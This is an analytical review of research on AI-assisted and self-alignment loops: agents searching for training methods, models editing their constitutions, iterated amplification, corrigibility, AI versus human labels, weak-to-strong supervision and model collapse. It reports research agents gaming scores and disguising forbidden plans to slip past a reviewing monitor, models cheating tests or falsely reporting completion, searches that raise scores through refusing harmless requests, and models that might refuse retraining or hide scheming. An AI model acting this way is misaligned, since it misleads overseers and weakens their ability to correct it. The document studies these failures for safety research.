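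Like the KL divergence, the index doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. All four differences may be large when a model replaces a wrong program with a correct one in a different layout, and may all be close to zero when it changes a recommended dose from 5 milligrams to 50. A developer who cares about refusals or dosage errors would do better to test for those directly and compare the results with the original model's.

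Comparing each round with the last is still useful for catching sudden changes, such as the refund agent's collapse between rounds 50 and 60. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model, which serves as the fixed reference, is already misaligned, a low drift score means only that the model has stayed misaligned.

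## Models that do alignment research or rewrite their own principles

In most of the loops described so far, people designed the training method and decided what counted as good behaviour, while the model supplied answers or verdicts. In 2026, researchers gave models more of the work. AI agents at Anthropic invented training methods and tested them against goals that people had fixed. In a separate experiment, models edited the documents that set out their principles, so the goal could also change.

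### Agents that search for training methods

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already built an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of agents a wider task. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could propose almost any method for training open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked on ten failures, one at a time, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

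For each failure, four other agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, searches the web and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method before it sees any results.
3. A monitor, which also runs on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
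4. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a graphics processor used in data centres.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent shares the result and the code with the others.

The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark questions, or text written by the agent or any model larger than the target, so the agents couldn't have a stronger model show the target how to behave. In about three quarters of the methods, the target trained partly on its own text. Many of the methods were therefore forms of self-alignment, and the agents had to work out which form to use.

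People had chosen three to five benchmarks to measure each failure. For each benchmark $b$, with a perfect score of 1, the evaluator calculated how much of the room for improvement the method had used:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap. The evaluator combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores to uneven progress. A method that closes 50, 50 and 4 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 22 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 35. A method that makes no progress on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

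### Safety gains and the comparison with people

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the targets, and those models improved too. But some failures were far from solved. For sycophancy, the best method closed only 26 per cent of the gap.

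The improvement came with lower scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Scores fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The evaluator was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but with only 200 questions it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the recruits closed 20 per cent of the gap.

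The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and had no chance to revise them, whereas the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the best attempt is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say the results aren't a direct comparison between people and agents. The results do show the value of cheap repetition, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150.

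They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the teams converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts.

### Changing the method as well as the data

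Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could alter, to find out how much the freedom to change the method mattered.

| What the agents could change | Safety gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0 |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5 |
| Any permitted data, plus self-distillation from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7 |
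| Any permitted data and method | 26.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved little, even with free choice of data. Self-distillation accounted for most of the improvement. The winning method also altered the teacher's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match that teacher. Each row reports one run on the same small model, so the small difference between the first two rows is not meaningful, but the last row differs from both by a large margin.

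This result also complicates what the data processing inequality implies about closed loops. The target learned largely from its own text, but the agents used a great deal of outside information to choose how to train it. They drew on research papers and their own training, and they received a new score after every attempt.

### When a higher score stops meaning safer behaviour

An agent that optimises one benchmark can learn to pass that benchmark and little else. In one test, Chen and colleagues scored a team only on Open Prompt Injection, which measures whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model 12 per cent worse on the other. Three larger runs on jailbreaks, each scored on a single benchmark,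 also produced almost no average improvement on the others.

Using several benchmarks helped to a limited extent. The researchers took methods from different positions on the leaderboard and tested the resulting models with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

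| Model tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved most of the improvement measured in the audit. Methods above them scored higher but did little better in the audit. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, so they can't say whether progress had stopped or just slowed. For deception, a method could earn a slightly positive score while making the model do worse in the audit.

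Agents can also make a model look safer by teaching it to refuse more. Chen and colleagues ran a week-long search on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and combined ten kinds of harm into one score. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten kinds of harm, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests more often. Of the 73 methods rejected in that search, 69 had this fault. On the larger model, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the search ended, and none of the 112 later submissions did better.

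A search by trial and error also gives agents a reason to cheat. A monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts in the main study and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from these attempts. However, the count includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and the researchers say their agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

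### A weaker model trains a stronger one

So far the agents had been much more capable than the models they trained. Bootstrapping is harder because each model has to help align a successor that may be more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the target. The target scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index (158 to 156). It had received some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process.

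In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, built from templates and public datasets. It brought the early model's alignment score on Petri to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit, which covers only ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

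The experiment covers one round of bootstrapping. In a second round, the newly aligned model would have to research the alignment of its own successor. Greater honesty might make its reports more trustworthy, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model better at inventing training methods. The gains could therefore stay the same from one round to the next, or shrink as the successors became harder to test. People also built the tests and decided what would count as success, so the process still depended on human judgment.

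### Mistakes that no benchmark catches

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong over the whole chain. They imagine a plan in which Agent N helps people align Agent N+1 and estimate the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated chance is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps with Agent N+2.

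They argue that this plan could produce a dangerously wrong estimate even if none of the research agents is scheming. Much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide how well a laboratory honesty test predicts a powerful model's behaviour in the world. If developers train agents on human approval for such tasks, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss.

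An agent may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Current agents often fail in more obvious ways. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29 per cent of the time. People can catch this misconduct fairly easily now, but may not be able to when the task is to judge a safety argument.

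Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion when people combine them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and then ten studies all clear it. Each study would always clear an honest model and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance is 33 per cent. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and the overlap is harder to see when there are many papers.

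In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because an error might first show up when a dangerous system is released.

Chen and colleagues reply that their study avoids the problem because it uses benchmarks chosen beforehand to determine whether a method works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner make the claim more strongly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's blog, where they say that methods are judged by "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human".

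The reply is right that the evaluator tests the trained model directly, so an agent can't raise its score by writing a persuasive paper. But "objective" is too strong, because people approved each benchmark after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers, and language models grade some of the benchmarks. In the main Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the results. The research agents and their monitor were also Claude models, so all of these models may share the kind of blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

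The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research. In an earlier study, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The Anthropic researchers wanted to give agents well-specified problems like this one so that people would have time for vaguer ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect the early stages of automation to look much like this. They warn about later stages, when agents also choose the measures and interpret the results.

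### Models that edit their own constitutions

Lawfare uses the term "AI constitutions" for the long documents in which AI companies set out the values they want their models to have. In November 2026, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, reported in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* what happened when he let models edit the documents containing their guiding principles.

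Every model Naam tested added rules to make itself more honest and more diligent in protecting people from harm. They all also gave more weight to the wellbeing of users and society than to that of the company that made them. Naam calls the experiment "surprisingly positive" but also warns about Anthropic, loss of control and "handoverism", by which he seems to mean a willingness to hand control to AI.

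Editing a model's written principles doesn't change its weights. For the new rules to affect its behaviour, a developer would have to train the model on them, as in Constitutional AI, or put them in its prompt. Neither guarantees that the model will follow them. A model can write a good rule against deceiving people and still deceive them when a task puts it under pressure.

The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they have all learned from many of the same texts about how a trustworthy AI should behave, and their developers have trained them to value honesty. When asked to improve a constitution, they may produce what people would like to read. A developer could test whether the edits would help by training one copy of a model on the original document and another on the edited one, then giving both the same tests of honesty and harm.

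Those tests would have to stay the same, because editing the goal can raise a model's score without improving its behaviour. Suppose a constitution has ten rules and a model follows eight of them. If the model deletes one of the rules it breaks, it follows eight out of nine, and its score rises from 80 to 89 per cent. Adding a demanding rule would lower the score, so a model that had become stricter with itself would appear to be getting worse. The research agents at Anthropic could not edit their benchmarks in this way.

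Some edits could also make it harder for people to reverse the others. A rule about the model's own standing or its freedom to refuse, for example, could limit what its developer may do to it. Such a rule can benefit people, for instance by leading the model to refuse to help with fraud. But if the model could also use it to refuse retraining, any mistake in the rest of the document would become harder to fix.

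Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI, and wants people to use many different AIs to check one another. This would help when models edit constitutions, because a rival's model has less reason to favour an edit that benefits the model proposing it. It would help less with assumptions that all the models share. If each edited constitution guided the next editor, small changes could also accumulate, as they do when a developer compares each model only with the previous one.

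### Iterated amplification

The hope behind all this work is that a roughly aligned model could help make its successors more aligned. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed iterated amplification, an early and detailed version of this idea, and described it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in the 2018 paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

Suppose a person has to check a 200-page building plan, but an AI assistant can reliably check only 20 pages. The person divides the plan among ten copies of the assistant, then combines their findings. The developer next trains the assistant to give the combined answer by itself. In the following round, ten copies of the new assistant can check ten whole plans, and the person can judge how the buildings would work together as a district. If $X_t$ is the assistant in round $t$ and $H$ is the person, then

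$$X_{t+1}\approx\text{Amplify}(H,X_t)$$

where $\text{Amplify}(H,X_t)$ is the answer that the person reaches with the help of many copies of $X_t$. The approximation sign stands for training, which copies that answer imperfectly.

A person decides how to divide the questions and combine the answers, so this isn't a closed loop. In the 2018 experiments, a simple algorithm took the person's place, and the models learned tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. The results show that the training process can work, but those tasks have definite answers, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle questions of value.

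The method works only if people divide each question sensibly and training preserves the assistant's good behaviour as well as its skill. If either fails, errors can grow quickly. Suppose each larger question is divided into ten small ones, and the assistant gets 1 per cent of small questions wrong. It will get all ten right about 90 per cent of the time. If a new assistant copies the resulting answers and the process repeats, it will get ten of the larger questions right only 37 per cent of the time. A vote among several copies of the assistant would help only if they made different mistakes.

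Bowkis and colleagues point out that methods of this kind assume a person can judge each part correctly and that the parts fit together in a simple way. In a safety assessment, one part might be how much weight to give an experiment, which experts could dispute. The answers may also depend on one another, as with the ten studies above. Dividing the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has shown how often they are in alignment research.

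### The basin of attraction

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that such a process might tolerate some error at the start. An AI system is corrigible if it helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argued that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible over time, because people would want it to and it would help them. He compared this to a broad basin of attraction. Developers wouldn't have to make the first system perfectly corrigible, just as a ball doesn't have to start at the bottom of a bowl to end up there.

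The argument depends on several premises:

- The system's flaws have not damaged its willingness to accept correction.
- The system, or the people overseeing it, can recognise the flaws that remain.
- The system passes on its willingness to accept correction when it helps build a successor.
- Each new generation corrects flaws faster than training and greater capability create them.

An invented model shows how much depends on the last premise. Let $e_t$ be the share of situations in which generation $t$ acts against people's wishes. Each generation corrects a fraction $c(e_t)$ of the flaws, and $n$ is the amount of new ones:

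$$e_{t+1}=e_t-c(e_t)\,e_t+n,\qquad c(e)=0.5-e$$

A badly flawed system is worse at correcting itself, so $c$ falls as $e$ rises. If each generation adds new flaws in 4 per cent of situations, a system that starts at 30 per cent improves to 28 in the next generation and eventually settles at 10. The edge of the basin is at 40 per cent, so a system that starts at 45 gets worse. If the rate of new flaws rises from 4 to 7 per cent, the basin disappears and every system gets worse.

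This example also shows that a system inside the basin can still end up with flaws. It settles where correction balances new damage, and 10 per cent could be far too high if the remaining failures are serious.

### Would a flawed system correct its flaws?

One objection is that a system may try to preserve the flaw that people would most like to remove. A system with a goal of its own will usually have reason to resist correction and pass the goal on, because successors that share the goal are likely to advance it. Less dramatic flaws could persist too. A sycophantic model that helps design its successor's training might choose methods that please its overseers, and an overseer who enjoys the result may not notice anything wrong. The partly reversed judge in the mathematics example entrenched errors in a similar way.

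A system could also be eager to improve but move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model cares slightly too much about sparing people's feelings. It edits its constitution to allow comforting lies and trains a successor on that document, and the successor finds a few more occasions when a lie would be kind. Each model brings its behaviour closer to its values, but those values are moving away from what people want. In the equation above, $e$ measures the distance from people's wishes, so a system that measures the distance from its own wishes could report steady progress while $e$ was rising.

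Christiano's argument partly answers this, because a corrigible system can stay in the basin without the right values as long as it leaves the final decision to people. A model that wrongly approves of comforting lies could still tell its developers about the edit, accept their objection and help reverse it. This makes the first premise less demanding, but the argument then depends more on people's ability to see what is wrong. If the system's advice shapes what its overseers believe, their approval is no longer an independent check.

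Carlsmith (2025) offers another reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. It could then help people make the next generation safe without sharing all their values. This requires developers to know which inputs matter and whether good behaviour on their tests will carry over to those inputs. Good behaviour can easily fail to carry over, as it did for the agents that closed 71 per cent of one safety gap and none of another for the same failure.

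Developers also disagree about how close current models are to the basin. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both views can be reasonable if greater capability creates failures that are absent from today's models or too rare to measure. Chen and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach, since agents can't reduce a failure that nobody has built a test for. They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only over days of work, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

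The self-training experiments count against a simple version of the basin argument. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, safe models became unsafe and did not become safe again. But nobody asked those models to look for flaws or gave them a way to correct any, so the experiments did not test whether a corrigible system would repair itself. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 came closer to such a test, and the flaws did shrink, with an outside audit to identify them. Neither study measured how quickly correction proceeds compared with new damage over several generations, which is the measurement that matters most to the basin argument.

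### Could alignment be easier for AIs than for people?

In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) describes an argument "I love but disagree with": if alignment is hard for people, it might be hard for AIs too. On this argument, an AI that worried about losing its goals might slow down research, or refuse to build a more capable successor, until it knew how to pass those goals on, and this would slow runaway AI progress.

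The disagreement rests partly on the idea that machine values may be "wider" than human ones. An AI might accept a wider range of outcomes, just as robots can work across a wider range of temperatures than people find comfortable. By human standards, a future in which everyone seemed happy but nobody was conscious would be terrible, even though it would contain almost everything people care about. If an AI's values are less demanding, it could build a successor with slightly different goals and be satisfied with the outcome, whereas a person in the same position would have good reason to stop.

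This is speculation about possible minds, and no experiment supports it. An AI could also have a narrow goal, in which case a tiny error in its successor's version might ruin everything it cared about. But the argument shows that "self-alignment" is ambiguous. An AI that reliably passes its own goals to its successors has solved an alignment problem, although not the one people need solved. Those goals could stay very stable along a chain of such systems and still lead to outcomes people would hate.

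How narrow or wide values are also affects how reassuring the basin of attraction is. If human values are as narrow as frmsaul suggests, a process that settles close to them may not be close enough. But an AI with wide values might give up little by accepting human correction, because many futures could satisfy its values, including the one people choose.

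## What external supervision adds, and where it fails

Christiano's basin argument relies on overseers to notice what a system gets wrong, so the quality of their judgements matters a great deal. Comparisons such as SOFT against AlpaGasus-2 can't isolate the effect of that quality, because the two models differed in their prompts as well as their teacher. Better experiments keep the task and the trained model the same and change only the source of the judgements.

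### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early test of this kind, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human comparisons of pairs of answers, and another on comparisons of the same pairs by PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the small model by reinforcement learning, and asked people to judge the results.

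| Result | AI labels (%) | Human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the untrained model's | 71 | 73 |
| Helpful replies preferred to the untrained model's | 63 | 64 |
| Replies rated harmless (untrained model: 64) | 88 | 76 |

"Untrained" here means before reinforcement learning. The first two differences could easily be due to chance, and in direct comparisons people liked both models about equally. AI labels did clearly better than human labels on harmlessness. This seems odd, because even with the best prompt PaLM 2 L agreed with the human verdicts on harm only 72 per cent of the time. The people who rated the final replies may have judged harm more like PaLM 2 L than like the original labellers, or the original labels may have contained many mistakes.

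A self-alignment loop usually has a weaker judge than that, so Lee and colleagues also used PaLM 2 XS to label summaries for a model of the same size. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the untrained model 68 per cent of the time, not significantly below the 71 per cent with the large labeller. Yet the small labeller agreed with human verdicts on only 62.7 per cent of pairs, against 78.0 per cent for the large one. A reward model trained on thousands of noisy verdicts can average out much of the noise, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

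The labeller and the trained model were the same size but had been fine-tuned differently. For helpful replies, the researchers went further and used copies of one saved model in both roles. One copy stayed frozen and scored the other's replies from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. People preferred the trained copy's replies 66 per cent of the time. All these experiments covered a single stage of training, so they can't show whether a small judge would still be good enough in later rounds.

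### Cheap labels and accurate labels

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They compared the two using equal numbers of labels, so an equal budget would have bought over ten times as many AI labels. But extra labels reduce only random error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. If the two probabilities differ systematically, more AI labels give a more precise estimate of the model's preferences but don't bring that estimate closer to people's preferences.

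Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two correct answers, and opinion is about evenly split. An AI judge that underestimates this rate by 5 percentage points will be off by that much no matter how many pairs it labels. An estimate from a hundred human labels has a typical random error of 5 points, so it is about as accurate as one from an unlimited number of AI labels.

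The developer can also have the AI label everything, then use the hundred human labels to estimate its bias and correct for it. If the AI and the people agree on 95 per cent of pairs, the typical error falls to about 2 points. At 78 per cent agreement, which PaLM 2 L reached on summaries, it falls only to 4.7. This might help explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing by adding AI labels to human ones, although they expect other ways of combining them could work. The review describes 2026 research that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones and proves conditions under which this recovers people's real preferences. In a loop, the developer would have to repeat the correction as the model began to write new kinds of answers, because the AI judge's bias could change with them.

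Human labels contain errors too. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that annotators comparing summaries agreed 73 to 77 per cent of the time. If every pair of summaries had a right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, 75 per cent agreement would mean each annotator was right about 85 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but it still ends up in the training signal.

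Human and AI labels may also produce different faults. In some summaries, the model trained on human labels invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, where the model trained on AI labels did not. The model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when annotators scored 70 summaries without knowing which model wrote them, the scores showed no significant difference between the models. Lee and colleagues still want trained experts to set the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased AI judge could do serious harm.

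Developers have since given AI judges more to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same main title as the review, describes a shift from using AI judges to replace human comparisons to using them to score answers against rubrics in areas with no checkable answer. Developers also have the fewest ways to detect a biased judge in those areas.

### Weak supervisors for strong models

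People will find it harder to supply accurate labels as models take on work that people can't easily judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the supervisor's place. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

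$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's score}}$$

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

The students, which included GPT-4, nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but over 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. The third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, is the closest of the three to alignment. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap on that task.

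A student can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot about the task in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to do. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task rose and then started to fall before it had gone through the data once. Using correct answers to stop training at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap on that task, and about 15 more on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses theory to trace the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and it also warns against training on weak labels for too long.

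Burns and colleagues got the student to copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes by adding a second training term, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they differ from the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The term slightly reduced performance when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. It is a kind of sharpening, constrained by outside labels.

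"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested bootstrapping directly. The smallest model labelled training data for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled data for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. On chess, this worked much better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. Suppose four models would score 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the smallest supervises the largest directly and the largest recovers 10 per cent of the gap between their scores, it scores 53 per cent. If each student in the chain recovers 40 per cent of the gap between its supervisor's score and the score it would get with correct labels, the three students score about 54, 60 and 68 per cent.

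In preliminary experiments, the chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues expected this, because on those tasks small steps had not recovered a larger share of the gap than big ones. Although nobody supplied new labels, each round introduced a larger model with more knowledge from pretraining, an advantage that most self-alignment loops lack.

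The experiments may make supervision look easier than it will be. The large models had seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining and could draw on it, but future models may not have such examples for abilities beyond the human level. A future model will also probably predict very well what people would say, including their mistakes, so human errors might be easier for it to copy than a small model's errors were for the large models.

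### ANCHOR: a second model reviews the loop

An outside supervisor can also intervene throughout a long run. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, added one to Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the loops in which a model sets itself problems and learns from solving them. The supervisor was a separate Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and fixed weights. It reviewed five phases of each step:

1. The problem that the model proposes.
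2. Its plan for solving the problem.
3. Its written reasoning.
4. Its answer.
5. The results of checking the answers, given as statistics for the whole batch.

For the first four phases, the supervisor writes comments on individual problems. A summary of these comments and the statistics then goes into the model's system prompt for later steps. The supervisor can therefore change what the model reads but doesn't set its rewards. It may flag redundant steps in a plan or dangerous code, but it may not supply a correction. Its human-written instructions are to look for malicious commands, wasted resources and attempts to manipulate rewards.

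The researchers also trained each model with general safety rules in the prompt and no supervisor, to test whether a fixed prompt could work as well as the supervisor with fewer resources. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests, averaged over three test sets.

| Model and loop | Before the loop (%) | Loop alone (%) | With fixed prompt (%) | With supervisor (%) |
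|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, R-Zero | 20.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Zero | 19.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |

The supervisor helped all six models, and it beat the fixed prompt for every one of them on all three of the study's safety measures. The benefit varied a lot, though, and the supervisor reversed less than a fifth of the damage to the smallest model. The two Qwen3 models were base models, without ordinary safety training, and had become safer on this measure even without help.

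Another measure was resistance to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, resistance fell from 61.0 to 34.1 per cent with the loop alone. It was 43.9 per cent with the fixed prompt and 73.2 per cent with the supervisor. These scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test had only 41 cases. If so, the supervisor beat the fixed prompt by 12 cases for this model but by only one for the 14-billion-parameter model.

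Capability changed little. The supervised models beat those with the fixed prompt in 7 of 12 comparisons on coding and mathematics. Compared with the loop alone, the supervisor raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's coding score from 59.5 to 61.0 and lowered its mathematics score from 39.1 to 37.5.

Shi and colleagues removed one review phase at a time to find out which mattered. Without the statistics on results, scores on the five capability and safety measures worsened by an average of 14.3 per cent. They worsened by 6.2 per cent without comments on the reasoning, and by 1.7 per cent without comments on the answers. The supervisor may therefore have helped more by reporting how often the solutions had passed an automatic check than by giving its opinion.

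The supervisor also achieved most of its effect by reviewing only 30 to 40 per cent of the material. Two stronger supervisors improved 18 of 20 scores, mostly by modest amounts. Shi and colleagues also cite R-Few, a 2025 method that stabilises a self-evolving model with limited human guidance, so a loop may need only occasional outside help.

When the supervisor reviewed every phase, training steps took up to 16 per cent longer, though one model's steps were slightly faster. The supervisor also needs processors to run on. It came from the Qwen family, as did all the models it reviewed, so it may have missed some of the same things they did.

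### What happens when nothing new comes in

The collapse experiments remove outside information altogether. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut the model's perplexity on such text from 115 to 34 (lower is better), but later generations lost part of that gain. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth generation after it wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

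When the researchers included a random 10 per cent of the original articles in every generation, performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for twice as many passes through the data, so the original articles may not fully explain this result.

A simpler case shows why variety disappears. If you fit a bell curve to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the curve, and keep repeating this with the new numbers, each estimate of the spread will be a little too high or too low by chance. These errors are proportional to the current spread, and it takes a 100 per cent rise to undo a 50 per cent fall. The typical variance therefore halves about every 70 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually reaches zero for any fixed sample size.

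Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. When the new text replaced the old, the models got steadily worse at predicting real stories from the collection. When the researchers kept the original stories and every later batch, the models' predictions stayed as good or improved slightly, even though the originals made up only a fifth of the data by the fifth model.

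Keeping everything also makes the dataset larger, so the researchers tested whether size alone prevented the decline by training models on equally large datasets that contained only the newest model's text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. Take the first model's error as one unit. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds another full unit. If all data accumulates, generation $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$, and

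$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 units. With growing datasets of purely synthetic text, generation $i$ adds about $1/i$ units, so the error grows without limit. After 100 generations, the three errors are about 100, 1.63 and 5.2 units.

So a loop may avoid collapse without fresh data, as long as it keeps the data it started with. That data has to come from outside the loop, but humans don't have to write it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in this experiment. But a limit on the error doesn't mean that the model improves. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, quality still declined slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on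 the real data alone.

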